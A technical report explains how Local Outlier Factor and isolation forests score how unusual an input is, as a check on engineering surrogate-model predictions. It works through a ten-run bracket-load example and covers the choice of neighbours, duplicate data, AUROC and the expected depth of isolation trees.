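# Local Outlier Factor and Isolation Forests as Checks on Machine-Learning Predictions in Engineering, and How to Test Them Before Use

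## Why a model's inputs need checking

In engineering, a predictive model, often a neural network, estimates a quantity such as the stress in a bracket after fitting its parameters to examples with known answers. Engineers often train one to replace a simulation that takes hours, because the model answers in a fraction of a second. It returns an answer for every input, even one quite unlike its training examples, and a bad estimate has the same format as a good one. A novelty detector runs alongside the model and scores how unusual each input is, so that engineers can set doubtful predictions aside. Two common general-purpose detectors are Local Outlier Factor (LOF), which compares how crowded the data are around a point with how crowded they are around its neighbours, and isolation forest, which counts how many random cuts it takes to separate a point from the rest.

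### What a model learns from examples

Lloyd's Register, which certifies ships and industrial equipment, commissioned a study in the 1990s on how its assessors might judge neural networks. The resulting thesis, *Validation and Verification of Embedded Neural Systems* (Paven, 1996), contrasted two ways to model a marine engine. An engineer can work out the physical processes, write down their equations and program software to solve them, in principle without using an engine. Or the engineer can collect data from a real engine and train a model to reproduce the relationships in the data. A model that replaces a slow simulation combines both approaches. The simulation solves the equations for a limited number of chosen inputs, and the model learns from the results. Once trained, the model does not use the equations. It is in effect a curve, or in many dimensions a surface, fitted to the simulation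 results.

Training adjusts the model's parameters to shrink the gap between its outputs and the known answers. Engineers then test the model on runs they kept out of training. A small average error on those runs is good evidence that the model is accurate, but only for inputs like the ones tested. Suppose one operating condition supplies one input in 10,000. A test of 1,000 inputs has roughly a 10 per cent chance of including that condition. If it appears once, with an error fifty times the usual size, the average error rises by only about 5 per cent.

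An engineer might run a slow simulation of a bracket at ten loads, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 12, 13, 14, 15 and 16 kilonewtons, and train a model to predict the results from the load alone. Suppose the engineer then needs predictions for three new loads: 8, in the gap between the two groups; 20, just outside the range; and 100, far outside it. The model may do well in tests at loads such as 2.5 or 14.5. But if the bracket buckles at 60, neither the ten runs nor further tests close to them will reveal it. Having data on both sides of 8 helps, but a response that runs straight across the gap and one that dips in the middle could fit the ten runs equally well.

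A model in use can receive inputs unlike its training data for several reasons. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a survey of models that can decline to answer, points out that no training set covers every situation, sensors break, conditions drift over time, and some people construct inputs to mislead a model. Design optimisation can also produce unfamiliar inputs, because an optimiser that searches a model for the best design can settle far from the training data, at a point where the model wrongly predicts an excellent result. For this reason, *Constraint Learning to Define Trust Regions in Predictive-Model Embedded Optimization* (2022) proposes constraints that keep the search away from inputs that an isolation forest classes as outliers.

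### Trustability and the error limit

Trustability here means how far an engineer can rely on a single prediction for its intended use, unlike overall accuracy, which describes the model as a whole. To measure it, the engineer sets an error limit, the largest error the application can tolerate, and treats any prediction with a larger error as untrustworthy. Suppose the full simulation gives a stress of 200 megapascals for the bracket. If the limit is 5 megapascals, a prediction of 203 is trustworthy but a prediction of 210 is not. For a rough first sizing with a limit of 15 megapascals, the prediction of 210 would also be trustworthy.

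The survey by Hendrickx and colleagues defines a tolerance error, $\varepsilon$, that closely matches the error limit. If $h^*(x)$ is the true answer for input $x$ and $h(x)$ is the model's prediction, an ideal check would reject the prediction whenever the distance between $h(x)$ and $h^*(x)$ is greater than $\varepsilon$. For classification, where an answer is either right or wrong, they usually set $\varepsilon$ to zero; for numerical predictions, a positive value allows small errors. Nobody can run this ideal check in service, because $h^*(x)$ is unknown when the model is needed. A practical check has to use information available at the time, which always includes the input.

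Hendrickx and colleagues separate two reasons for rejecting a prediction. Novelty rejection applies when the input is too dissimilar to the training examples. Ambiguity rejection applies when the model fails to capture the true relationship, even if examples are plentiful, either because similar inputs have different outputs (when an important variable is missing, say) or because the chosen type of model is too simple. LOF and isolation forest usually work only from inputs, so they act as a filter in front of the predictive model. An engineer can add this filter to an existing model of any type, and it avoids computing predictions that nobody would use. But it has no information about where the predictive model goes wrong, so engineers can typically use it only for novelty rejection.

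### Outliers, novelties and out-of-distribution inputs

Hodge and Austin (2004), in *A survey of outlier detection methodologies*, found that authors used "outlier detection", "novelty detection", "anomaly detection" and several other names for techniques that were often fundamentally identical. The distinction between outlier detection and novelty detection is still worth keeping. *Novelty and Outlier Detection*, part of the documentation for the widely used software library scikit-learn, bases it on the data an engineer uses to fit the algorithm.

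Outlier detection means finding unusual points already in the data set. For example, one of the ten bracket runs might be a simulation that failed to converge and returned nonsense, which the engineer would want to remove before training. In novelty detection, the engineer treats the training data as normal and checks whether a new point, not used in fitting, belongs with them. Checking loads of 8, 20 and 100 against the finished set of ten runs is novelty detection, the task that matters for a model in service.

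Outlier detection and novelty detection can give opposite answers about the same point. Suppose fifty new readings arrive, all close to 100. If the engineer pools them with the ten training loads and searches the whole set for outliers, the fifty form the largest and densest group, and the original ten may look like outliers. If the engineer compares each new reading with the ten training loads alone, all fifty are novel. According to scikit-learn, novelties may form a dense cluster as long as it lies where the training data are sparse, whereas outlier detectors assume that outliers do not cluster densely. Both LOF and isolation forest began as outlier detectors, and they are not guaranteed to work as well on new inputs. *Isolation Forest in Novelty Detection Scenario* (2025) traces one weakness to the forest fixing its cuts before the new point arrives.

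Novelty detection also suits engineering because it needs only examples of normal operation, which are usually plentiful, while examples of failure are scarce or expensive. Hodge and Austin give the example of aircraft engines, where nobody wants to sabotage an engine to obtain abnormal running data. *A review of novelty detection* (2014) likewise describes the approach as the usual choice where abnormal data are too few to model directly. The detector does, however, depend on what its training data treat as normal. If the data omit a legitimate way of operating, the detector will flag it, and if they include bad runs, it will later accept similar bad inputs.

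A third term, out-of-distribution input, comes from the study of neural networks. A distribution here is the process that generates inputs, together with how often it produces each kind. Standard methods assume that inputs during use come from the same distribution as the training data. An out-of-distribution input comes from a different one. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) notes that models can report misleading confidence values for such inputs, which is one reason not to use a model's own confidence as the check.

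An input is out-of-distribution if it comes from a different distribution than the training data, while a novelty score measures how unusual the input's values are compared with that data. The two usually agree, but not always. For example, a load sensor that has jammed at 3 produces out-of-distribution readings that fall among the training loads, so no score computed from the load alone will detect them. A rare but legitimate load can also come from the same distribution as the training data and still score as highly unusual.

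### Bishop's procedure for validating neural networks

The idea of using novelty to decide when to rely on a network goes back at least to the early 1990s. In 1992, *Detecting Novel Classes with Applications to Fault Diagnosis* described a classifier that could reject kinds of fault absent from its training, and reported results on a NASA diagnosis task. *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (Bishop, 1994) made the proposal closest to the subject of this report. Bishop argued that industry was slow to adopt neural networks partly because developers found it hard to show that a trained network would keep producing reliable outputs in routine use. He identified novel inputs as an important potential source of error and set out to relate an input's novelty to the output's reliability.

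The application was monitoring pipelines that carry oil, water and gas together. Operators want to know how much of each fluid is in the pipe without opening it. Bishop and James's *Analysis of Multiphase Flows Using Dual-energy Gamma Densitometry and Neural Networks* describes one method, which passes several beams of gamma rays through the pipe and analyses the measurements with a neural network. The three fluids can be arranged in many ways inside the pipe, and the arrangement affects how the readings translate into quantities. In the field, the fluids may be in an arrangement that was not in the network's training data.

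Bishop's argument starts from the quantity that training minimises. For a network with one output and a very large training set, the average squared error is

$$E = \int \big(y(x) - \bar t(x)\big)^2\, p(x)\,dx \;+\; \int v(x)\,p(x)\,dx .$$

Here $y(x)$ is the network's output for input $x$, $\bar t(x)$ is the average correct answer at that input, $v(x)$ is the scatter of the correct answers around their average, and $p(x)$ is the density of training inputs around $x$. Training can change only the first term, in which $p(x)$ multiplies every squared error. If training inputs are 1,000 times denser in one region than in another, a squared error of 1 in the sparse region adds no more to that term than a squared error of 0.001 in the dense region. Where the density is close to zero, errors add almost nothing to the term, so training does little to correct them.

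This is a reason to measure $p(x)$ for each new input. Hodge and Austin mention estimating it with Parzen windows, a method that places a small bell-shaped curve on every training point and averages the curves. Elsewhere in their survey, they describe Bishop's density model as a Gaussian mixture, which uses fewer curves and chooses how many by testing on data left out of the fit. Confidence in the network's prediction is high when the density is high, because the network is interpolating among familiar cases, and low when it has to extrapolate to inputs of low density. *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020) summarises the decision rule as a one-sided threshold on the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the estimated density. An input counts as novel if its log-likelihood falls below the threshold, and is never flagged for having too high a density.

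For the invented bracket, we can compute such a score by putting a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 kilonewton on each of the ten training loads and taking minus the natural logarithm of the density, so that a higher score means a more unusual input. A familiar load of 2 kilonewtons then scores about 2.3, while loads of 8, 20 and 100 score 10.5, 11.2 and about 3,500. The load of 8, in the gap between training loads, and the load of 20, just outside their range, score almost the same because both are 4 kilonewtons from the nearest training load. The scores also depend on the standard deviation the engineer chooses. With a standard deviation of 4, the load of 2 scores 3.0 and the load of 8 scores 3.4, so the score barely distinguishes a load in the gap from a familiar one.

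The procedure measured the density of training inputs around a new input, not the error of the prediction. The equation gives good reason to expect larger errors where density is low, because training does little to make the model accurate there. Its predictions may still be accurate, however, if a smooth relationship continues unchanged where there is no data. The second term of the equation points to the opposite failure, since predictions can be badly wrong even in the densest part of the data if the correct answers there vary widely. Any detector that scores only inputs has both problems, so its usefulness depends on how often high scores coincide with large errors.

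### False alarms, missed failures and AUROC

An engineer turns a novelty score into a decision by setting a threshold and flagging every input that scores above it. Flagged inputs go to a fallback, such as running the full simulation or asking an engineer. A false alarm is a flagged input whose prediction was within the error limit, and a missed failure is an unflagged input whose prediction was outside it. For example, if 10 of 100 inputs have predictions outside the limit, and the detector flags 8 of these along with 7 others, there are 7 false alarms and 2 missed failures. Coverage is the share of inputs left unflagged, here 85 per cent.

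A false alarm on the bracket wastes a few hours of computing, while a missed failure may put a part into service with the wrong stress figure. As the threshold rises, the number of false alarms falls or stays the same, and the number of missed failures rises or stays the same. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting, for every possible threshold, the share of untrustworthy predictions caught against the share of acceptable predictions flagged.

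The area under the ROC curve, or AUROC, summarizes the curve in one number. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen untrustworthy prediction has a higher novelty score than a randomly chosen acceptable one, with ties counting as half. Suppose two untrustworthy predictions score 0.9 and 0.4, and three acceptable ones score 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6. The untrustworthy prediction scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. The AUROC is 1 for a perfect ranking and averages 0.5 for a random one.

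The meaning of an AUROC depends on which cases evaluators decide the detector should rank high. Researchers in out-of-distribution detection usually test whether a score separates inputs from two different sources. An engineer needs the score to separate predictions that exceed the error limit from those that don't, and a detector can do well at the first task and poorly at the second. An AUROC also doesn't supply a threshold. With the five scores above, a threshold of 0.7 gives no false alarms and one missed failure, while a threshold of 0.35 gives one false alarm and no missed failures.

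## How Local Outlier Factor scores a new input

LOF compares the density of the data around an input with the density around that input's neighbours. This helps when engineers have sampled some operating conditions much more closely than others. If they ran an engine at hundreds of speeds near idle and only a few near full power, a gap of 50 revolutions per minute is wide near idle and ordinary near full power. No single threshold on a density score like Bishop's suits both regions.

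*LOF* (2000), by Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues, shows the need for comparing a point with its local surroundings, using a two-dimensional data set of 502 points: a loose cluster of 400, a tight cluster of 100, and two strays. The first stray is far from everything. The second is just outside the tight cluster, closer to it than points in the loose cluster are to one another. An existing definition counted a point as an outlier if at least a chosen percentage of the data lay beyond a chosen distance from it. The paper shows that no choice of percentage and distance flags the second stray without also flagging points in the loose cluster. If the distance is too short for the second stray to have any neighbours, the points in the loose cluster have none either. If the distance is longer, the stray has neighbours in the tight cluster, and many points in the loose cluster have no more neighbours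 than it does.

### From distances to a local density

LOF has one main setting, the number of neighbours $k$, which Breunig and colleagues call MinPts. It also needs a distance $d(p,o)$ between any two inputs $p$ and $o$, and the score is meaningful only if that distance is. For the bracket, the distance is the difference between two loads in kilonewtons. When each input has several variables in different units, engineers must first decide how to scale them, as a later section explains.

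The k-distance of a point is the distance to its $k$th nearest training point, not counting the point itself. Its neighbourhood, $N_k(p)$, contains every training point within that distance, so a tie can give it more than $k$ members. In the example of ten training loads (0 to 4 and 12 to 16 kilonewtons) with $k=2$, the load of 3 has the loads of 2 and 4 as neighbours, both 1 kilonewton away, so its k-distance is 1. The load of 4, at the edge of its group, has the loads of 3 and 2 as neighbours, so its k-distance is 2.

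LOF does not use the plain distance from $p$ to a neighbour $o$. It uses the reachability distance,

$$\text{reach-dist}_k(p,o) = \max\{\,k\text{-distance}(o),\; d(p,o)\,\},$$

which is the plain distance unless $p$ is closer to $o$ than the k-distance of $o$, in which case it is that k-distance. Breunig and colleagues introduced this floor to reduce random fluctuations among points that are close together, and a larger $k$ strengthens the smoothing. Suppose a new load moves from 4.1 to 4.5. Its average plain distance to its two nearest training loads, 4 and 3, rises by two thirds, from 0.6 to 1.0. Its average reachability distance rises by only 13 per cent, from 1.55 to 1.75.

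The local reachability density is the inverse of the average reachability distance from a point to its neighbours:

$$\text{lrd}_k(p) = \left(\frac{1}{|N_k(p)|}\sum_{o\in N_k(p)} \text{reach-dist}_k(p,o)\right)^{-1}.$$

Here $|N_k(p)|$ is the number of neighbours. Short distances give a high density and long ones a low density. LOF is then the average density of the neighbours divided by the point's own density:

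$$\text{LOF}_k(p) = \frac{1}{|N_k(p)|}\sum_{o\in N_k(p)} \frac{\text{lrd}_k(o)}{\text{lrd}_k(p)}.$$

A score near 1 means that the data are about as dense around the point as around its neighbours. A score of 3 means that the density around the point is a third of the average density around its neighbours (Le Mailloux, Bastide and colleagues, 2025, *Goodness of Fit for Bayesian Generative Models with Applications in Population Genetics*).

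### The bracket loads with k = 2

The new load of 8 has two nearest training loads, 4 and 12, each 4 kilonewtons away. Both have a k-distance of 2, which is less than 4, so both reachability distances are 4 and the density at 8 is

$$\text{lrd}_2(8) = \left(\frac{4+4}{2}\right)^{-1} = 0.25.$$

The next step is the density at each neighbour. The load of 4 has neighbours 3 and 2, whose k-distances are both 1. Its reachability distances are therefore $\max\{1,1\}=1$ and $\max\{1,2\}=2$, which average 1.5, and its density is $1/1.5$, or about 0.667. The load of 12 is its mirror image and has the same density. So

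$$\text{LOF}_2(8) = \frac{(0.667+0.667)/2}{0.25} \approx 2.67.$$

The same steps give the other scores:

| Load (kN) | Two nearest training loads | Average reachability distance | Average density of neighbours | LOF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (new) | 4 and 12 | 4.0 | 0.667 | 2.67 |
| 20 (new) | 16 and 15 | 4.5 | 0.667 | 3.00 |
| 100 (new) | 16 and 15 | 84.5 | 0.667 | 56.3 |
| 4 (training) | 3 and 2 | 1.5 | 0.833 | 1.25 |
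| 2 (training) | 1 and 3 | 1.0 | 0.667 | 0.67 |

Eight of the ten training loads score 1.25, and the middle loads of the two groups, 2 and 14, score 0.67. All three new loads score well above both values. Beyond the end of the data, the score rises by two thirds for each extra kilonewton, because the neighbours stay the same and only the distance to them changes. The score of 56.3 at 100 measures spacing, so it does not mean that the prediction there is nineteen times as wrong as the prediction at 20.

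### Limits on the score

Breunig and colleagues proved that points deep inside a cluster score close to 1. Let $\varepsilon$ (here not the error limit) be the largest reachability distance within the cluster divided by the smallest, minus 1. If all of a point's neighbours, and all of their neighbours, belong to the cluster, then

$$\frac{1}{1+\varepsilon} \le \text{LOF}(p) \le 1+\varepsilon.$$

In an evenly spread cluster, $\varepsilon$ is small, so the score is close to 1. This holds for both loose and tight clusters because $\varepsilon$ depends on a ratio of distances rather than on their absolute size.

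A more general theorem covers any point. Write $\text{direct}_{\min}$ and $\text{direct}_{\max}$ for the smallest and largest reachability distances from $p$ to its neighbours, and $\text{indirect}_{\min}$ and $\text{indirect}_{\max}$ for the smallest and largest from those neighbours to their own neighbours. Then

$$\frac{\text{direct}_{\min}(p)}{\text{indirect}_{\max}(p)} \le \text{LOF}(p) \le \frac{\text{direct}_{\max}(p)}{\text{indirect}_{\min}(p)}.$$

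For the load of 8, both direct distances are 4 and the indirect distances are 1 or 2, so the score must lie between 2 and 4. The limits are close together when the distances vary little. If the direct and indirect distances each vary by 10 per cent either side of their midpoints, the gap between the limits is about 40 per cent of the ratio of the midpoints.

The limits can be very loose when the neighbours come from clusters of different densities. Suppose a new input has a reachability distance of 4 to every neighbour. Half of the neighbours belong to a tight cluster with reachability distances of 0.1, and half to a loose one with distances of 2. The general theorem only bounds the score between 2 and 40. Breunig and colleagues gave a second theorem for this case, which weights each cluster by its share of the neighbours. It gives a score of exactly $4\times(0.5/0.1+0.5/2)=21$, of which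 the tight cluster contributes 20. An input between two well-sampled regions can therefore get a high score almost entirely because one of the regions is very dense.

### Choosing k

The bracket scores depend heavily on $k$. The table below uses the original rule for ties, which lets a neighbourhood have more than $k$ members.

| k | LOF at 8 | LOF at 20 | LOF at 100 | Highest LOF of a training load |
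|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.67 | 3.00 | 56.3 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 1.93 | 2.10 | 35.6 | 1.07 |
| 4 | 1.44 | 1.70 | 26.4 | 1.12 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 8.6 | 1.00 |

With $k=5$, the load in the gap looks more normal than any training load. Each group has five members, so a training load has only four neighbours in its own group, and its fifth is in the other group, 8 to 12 kilonewtons away. The k-distances of all ten training loads therefore rise to between 8 and 12 kilonewtons, and a new load 4 kilonewtons from the nearest run is not unusual by comparison. An engineer who wants LOF to flag loads in the gap must keep $k$ smaller than the number of training loads in either group.

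When $k$ is very small, the scores reflect accidents of spacing. When Breunig and colleagues computed LOF for points drawn from a single bell-shaped cluster, the spread of the scores stabilized only once $k$ reached about 10. With uniformly scattered points, which include no real outliers, a $k$ below 10 still gave some points scores well above 1. They therefore advised a minimum of 10, and found that 10 to 20 worked well as the lower end of the range of $k$ on most of their data sets. The ten bracket runs are too few to follow this advice, and $k=2$ is useful here only because the loads are so evenly spaced.

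They also advise setting the lower end of the range of $k$ to the size of the smallest group that should count as a cluster, against which other points can be outliers. The upper end should be the size of the largest group of neighbouring points that could all be outliers together. They demonstrated this with clusters of 10, 35 and 500 points. Members of the cluster of 10 were strong outliers for $k$ between 10 and 35. Members of the cluster of 35 became outliers from $k=45$, when their neighbourhoods began to include points from the cluster of 500. Someone who knows the machine has to judge whether 35 similar runs are a legitimate operating condition or a batch of mistakes.

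Because a score can rise and fall as $k$ changes, Breunig and colleagues recommended computing LOF for every $k$ in a range and keeping the maximum. Averaging can lower a high score, and taking the minimum can discard it. Le Mailloux and colleagues used the maximum over $k=5$ to 20, and *LOF* in Weka, an open-source machine-learning toolkit, uses the maximum over 10 to 40 by default. For the bracket, the maximum over $k=2$ to 5 keeps the scores of 2.67 and 3.00. It also keeps each normal input's highest score, so engineers need to set the threshold using scores computed the same way.

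scikit-learn uses a single $k$, with a default of 20. If the training set is too small for that, the software issues a warning and uses one less than the number of training points. On the ten bracket loads it would use $k=9$, and the new loads would score 0.98 at 8, 1.11 at 20 and 6.5 at 100. Someone who ignored the warning would have a detector that notices a load of 100 and is blind to the other two.

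### Scoring inputs against stored training data

LOF began as an outlier detector, but scikit-learn also offers a novelty mode for scoring new inputs. Goix and Gramfort implement it in two stages in *_lof.py*. Fitting finds the $k$ nearest neighbours of every training point and stores the distances and local densities. Scoring finds the $k$ training points nearest to the new input, uses their stored k-distances to compute the input's density, and divides the average of the neighbours' stored densities by the input's density.

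In novelty mode, only training points can be neighbours, so new inputs do not affect each other's scores. With $k=2$, the fifty readings close to 100 kilonewtons from the previous section would therefore each score about 56. In outlier mode, which pools them with the training loads, most would score near 1.

The documentation for scikit-learn's *LocalOutlierFactor* warns against scoring training points in novelty mode. The software would treat each point as a new input and include its stored copy, at distance zero, among its neighbours. Suppose one faulty run at 100 had entered the bracket's training data. With $k=2$, its ordinary LOF is 56.3. If it is scored again as a new input, its stored copy becomes one of its two neighbours and the score drops to 28.7. Novelty-mode scores of the training data are therefore a poor guide to what a normal score looks like. scikit-learn keeps the proper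 training scores separately, and scoring a set of normal inputs held back from fitting gives a more direct guide.

The detector must keep the training inputs while it is in use. With 100,000 training runs, 20 input variables and $k=20$, scikit-learn stores 2 million input values, 2 million neighbour distances and 200,000 densities and scores. At eight bytes each, these take up about 34 megabytes, plus any search index. A desktop computer can easily hold this much, but it can be too much for a small controller built into a machine.

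Most of the computing time goes into finding neighbours. The simplest method measures the distance from the new input to every training point, so the time per query is proportional to the size of the training set. For 100,000 points this takes milliseconds on an ordinary computer, which is negligible next to a simulation that takes hours. With few variables, a search index can avoid most of these comparisons. In timing tests by Breunig and colleagues, an index kept the time for processing a whole data set nearly proportional to its size with 2 or 5 variables, but lost much of its advantage with 10 or 20. Without an effective index, fitting requires comparing every training point with every other, so doubling the data quadruples the work.

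### Where relative density helps and where it misleads

Breunig and colleagues applied LOF to 375 players in Germany's top football league, using games played, goals per game and position. The third-highest score, 1.67, went to Hans-Jörg Butt, a goalkeeper who had scored seven goals. Seven goals would be unremarkable for a forward, but no other goalkeeper had scored any. Similarly, a coolant temperature can be normal at full power but abnormal at idle. A limit on temperature alone would miss that reading at idle, but LOF can catch it if the training data cover both conditions.

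Le Mailloux and colleagues compared LOF with a plain distance score on a problem close to novelty detection, checking whether observed genetic data could have come from a given model of a population's history. They ran the model many times and scored the observed data against the stored results. To test the scores, they generated data from a different history and counted how often each score led them to reject the model, with the false-rejection rate set at 5 per cent. In the hardest of three settings, which involved two similar histories of human populations, they rejected the wrong model about 65 per cent of the time using LOF and about 30 per cent using the distance to the nearest stored result. The stored results were much denser in some regions than in others, and a relative score should do well under those conditions.

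For finding predictions outside the error limit, as opposed to telling two sources of data apart, the absolute distance to the nearest training run can matter more than the relative density. Suppose the engineer adds three widely spaced runs to the bracket's training data, at 40, 60 and 80 kilonewtons. With $k=2$, the score for a new load of 100 falls from 56.3 to 1.29. A new load of 70 scores 0.97, which LOF treats as normal, although the nearest run is 10 kilonewtons away. The load of 8 is only 4 kilonewtons from the nearest run but still scores 2.67, which LOF treats as suspicious.

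The arithmetic is correct. The load of 70 is in a sparse region, but so are its neighbours, so the sparseness cancels out in the ratio. It still affects the predictive model, whose prediction at 70 could be far outside the error limit. This failure is a particular problem because engineers often have the fewest runs in extreme conditions, where a wrong prediction can do the most harm.

Tight clusters cause the opposite error, a high score for an input close to existing runs. Suppose the engineer adds five runs at 30.00, 30.01, 30.02, 30.03 and 30.04 kilonewtons to the original ten, perhaps because an optimiser was refining a design in tiny steps. A new load of 30.14 is only 0.10 kilonewtons above the nearest run, which probably changes the stress very little. Its average reachability distance is 0.105 and its neighbours have a density of about 66.7, so its score is 7.0. The load of 20, which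 is 4 kilonewtons from the nearest run, still scores 3.0. Any threshold low enough to flag the load of 20 therefore also flags 30.14.

Raising $k$ above the size of the tight cluster weakens this effect, but it can also hide real gaps, as in the bracket table. A simpler precaution is to record the distance to the nearest training run alongside the LOF score, which the software has to compute anyway. That distance is 10 for the load of 70 and 0.10 for the load of 30.14, which puts them in the order an engineer would expect. The engineer still has to choose a distance limit, which may differ between regions where the stress changes slowly and those where it changes quickly.

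### Repeated and faulty training points

Exact duplicates are the extreme case of the tight-cluster problem. If a training point has at least $k$ identical copies, all its reachability distances can be zero, which makes its density infinite. Duplicates are common in engineering data. A test rig may hold one setting for hours while a sensor records rounded values, or someone may merge two files that contain the same runs.

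Goix and Gramfort add $10^{-10}$ to the average reachability distance to avoid dividing by zero. This keeps the score finite, but it can still be far too high. Suppose the bracket's training data include three runs at exactly 30 kilonewtons, with $k=2$. Each run's neighbours are the other two, so its density is $10^{10}$. A new load of exactly 30 scores 1, but a load of 30.01 has a density of about 100 and scores about 100 million. That is nearly two million times the score of a load of 100 measured against the original ten runs.

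A scikit-learn contributor, HenriqueProj (2024), reported this fault in *Fix LocalOutlierFactor's output for data with duplicated samples* and at first proposed raising $k$ automatically above the number of copies. After review, the contributor replaced the automatic change with a warning, which scikit-learn adopted in *Version 1.6* (2024). The warning appears only in outlier mode, so an engineer setting up a check on a predictive model in novelty mode will not see it.

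Engineers therefore have to look for duplicates themselves before fitting. They can delete the extra copies, but this also deletes the information that the condition is common. Breunig and colleagues suggested instead defining the neighbourhood to include at least $k$ points at different positions. Neither remedy helps with near-duplicates, such as repeated readings that differ only by a little sensor noise, because these form a tight cluster and small departures from it will still score highly.

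Faulty runs in the training data lead to missed failures rather than false alarms. With one faulty run at 100 and $k=2$, a new load of 101 still scores 28.8, because its other neighbour is far away at 16. With three faulty runs, at 99, 100 and 101, both neighbours of a new load of 102 are faulty, and it scores 1.17. In general, $k+1$ faulty runs close together are enough to form a cluster, because each then has $k$ faulty neighbours. A unit-conversion mistake in one batch of simulations could easily produce that many.

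Engineers can look for such clusters by first running LOF in outlier mode on the training data, with $k$ at least as large as the biggest batch of mistakes they think the data might contain. For the three faulty runs, $k=3$ is enough. Each faulty run has only two others near it, so its third neighbour is the load of 16, and it scores 12.7. If the faulty runs stay in the data, novelty mode with $k=3$ does not flag the new load of 102, because its neighbours are the three faulty runs and its score is exactly 1.

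## How an isolation forest scores a new input

An isolation forest cuts the training data at random and counts how many cuts it takes to isolate a point, rather than measuring distance or density. Fei Tony Liu, Kai Ming Ting and Zhi-Hua Zhou introduced the method in 2008 and described it more fully in 2012. They started from the observation that outliers are few and different from the rest. A random cut is likely to fall in the wide empty space beside an outlier, so a few cuts usually isolate it, while a point closely surrounded by others needs many.

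### Random cuts and path length

To build one tree, the algorithm draws a random subsample of the training inputs. It picks one input variable at random, then a random cut value between the smallest and largest values of that variable in the subsample. Points below the cut go into the left branch and the others into the right. The algorithm repeats this in each branch, using only the range of the points there, until every point is alone or the tree reaches a depth limit. The number of cuts between the top of the tree and a point is the point's path length, or depth.

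In one possible tree for the ten bracket loads, the first cut, at 9.3 kilonewtons, separates the two groups. A cut at 15.6 in the upper group then isolates the load of 16 at depth 2. In the lower group, cuts at 1.7 and 3.5 isolate the load of 4 at depth 3. Another tree would have different cuts, so the algorithm builds many trees and averages the depths. To score a new input, the algorithm sends it down each finished tree, comparing it with the stored cut values, and records the depth at which the input stops.

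Hariri, Carrasco Kind and Brunner (2018), in *Extended Isolation Forest*, restate how the original method turns the average depth $E(h(x))$ into a score:

$$s(x) = 2^{-E(h(x))/c(n)}, \qquad c(n) = 2H(n-1) - \frac{2(n-1)}{n}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of points used to build each tree, and $H(i)$ is the sum $1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/i$. The normaliser $c(n)$ is the average depth of an unsuccessful search in a binary search tree, a data structure that branches in the same way. It also equals the average depth of $n$ evenly spaced points in one dimension. A point whose average depth is $c(n)$ scores 0.5. Shallower points score closer to 1, so a higher score means a more unusual input.

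The usual settings are 100 trees, 256 points per tree and a maximum depth of 8, which is the base-2 logarithm of 256. *Isolation forests* (Cortes, 2021) uses them to compare scoring rules. With these settings, $c(n)$ is about 10.2, and a point isolated by two cuts in every tree scores 0.87. If several points remain together at depth 8, the algorithm adds $c(m)$ to the depth to estimate the missing cuts, where $m$ is the number of points left. With 20 points left, the depth becomes 13.2, and the score is 0.41 if this happens in every tree.

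### Why small subsamples help

A tree with a maximum depth of 8 has at most 511 nodes, so 100 trees have at most 51,100. At 40 bytes per node, the forest takes up about 2 megabytes, however large the training set is. Scoring an input takes at most 800 comparisons. LOF, by contrast, has to keep every training run and search among them for neighbours.

Subsampling can also improve detection. When outliers form a cluster, each one takes more cuts to isolate, an effect Liu, Ting and Zhou called masking. Suppose 20 of 10,000 training runs are faulty and lie close together. About nine in ten random subsamples of 256 contain at most one of them, so most trees contain no faulty cluster. For one of these faulty runs, LOF would need $k$ to be at least 20 to include a neighbour outside the cluster. Subsampling also reduces swamping, in which normal points close to an outlier make it harder to isolate,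 because fewer of those points remain.

However, subsampling also thins out rare but legitimate conditions. If 10 of the 10,000 runs were at full power, about 77 per cent of the subsamples would contain none of them. Most trees would then treat a new full-power input as if those runs had never taken place.

### The expected depth in one dimension

For inputs with a single variable, there is no need to build a forest to find out what it would do on average. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Investigation on Inductive Bias of Isolation Forest*, derived the expected depth exactly. Number the training points in ascending order, $x_1$ to $x_n$, and let $g_k = x_{k+1} - x_k$ be the width of the gap after point $k$. For fully grown trees that each use all the points, the expected depth of $x_i$ is

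$$\bar h(x_i) = \sum_{k=1}^{i-1} \frac{g_k}{x_i - x_k} + \sum_{k=i}^{n-1} \frac{g_k}{x_{k+1} - x_i}.$$

The first sum covers the gaps to the left of the point and the second covers those to the right. Each term is the chance that a cut in that gap lengthens the point's path. For example, a cut between the loads of 3 and 4 lengthens the path of the load of 16 only if it comes before any cut between 4 and 16, because a cut between 4 and 16 would separate 16 from both smaller loads. Cut values are uniformly random, so the chance is the width of the gap divided by the distance from 3 to 16, or 1/13.

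Adding up all nine gaps gives the expected depth of the load of 16:

$$\tfrac{1}{16}+\tfrac{1}{15}+\tfrac{1}{14}+\tfrac{1}{13}+\tfrac{8}{12}+\tfrac{1}{4}+\tfrac{1}{3}+\tfrac{1}{2}+1 \approx 3.03.$$

The load of 4, at the inner edge of its group, has gaps on both sides:

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{4}+\tfrac{1}{3}+\tfrac{1}{2}+1\right)+\left(\tfrac{8}{8}+\tfrac{1}{9}+\tfrac{1}{10}+\tfrac{1}{11}+\tfrac{1}{12}\right) \approx 3.47.$$

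A real forest only approximates these values. For the load of 16, the depth varies from tree to tree with a standard deviation of about 1.07, so the average over 100 trees is typically within about 0.1 of the expected depth. Zheng and colleagues compared the formula with forests on synthetic and real data, one variable at a time, and found that the error shrank as the number of trees increased from 100 to 1,000.

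### The ten bracket loads

Zheng and colleagues also proved a result for points that were not in the training data. A new point beyond either end of the data has the same expected depth as the training point at that end. The expected depth of a new point in a gap is a linear interpolation between the expected depths of the training points on either side.

An isolation forest gives new loads of 20 and 100 the same score as the largest training load, 16. Every cut value lies between two training loads, so no cut is above 16, and at each cut the new loads go the same way as the load of 16. In the example tree, with cuts at 9.3 and 15.6, all three stop at depth 2. The three loads reach the same depth as one another in every tree, so adding more trees does not separate their scores.

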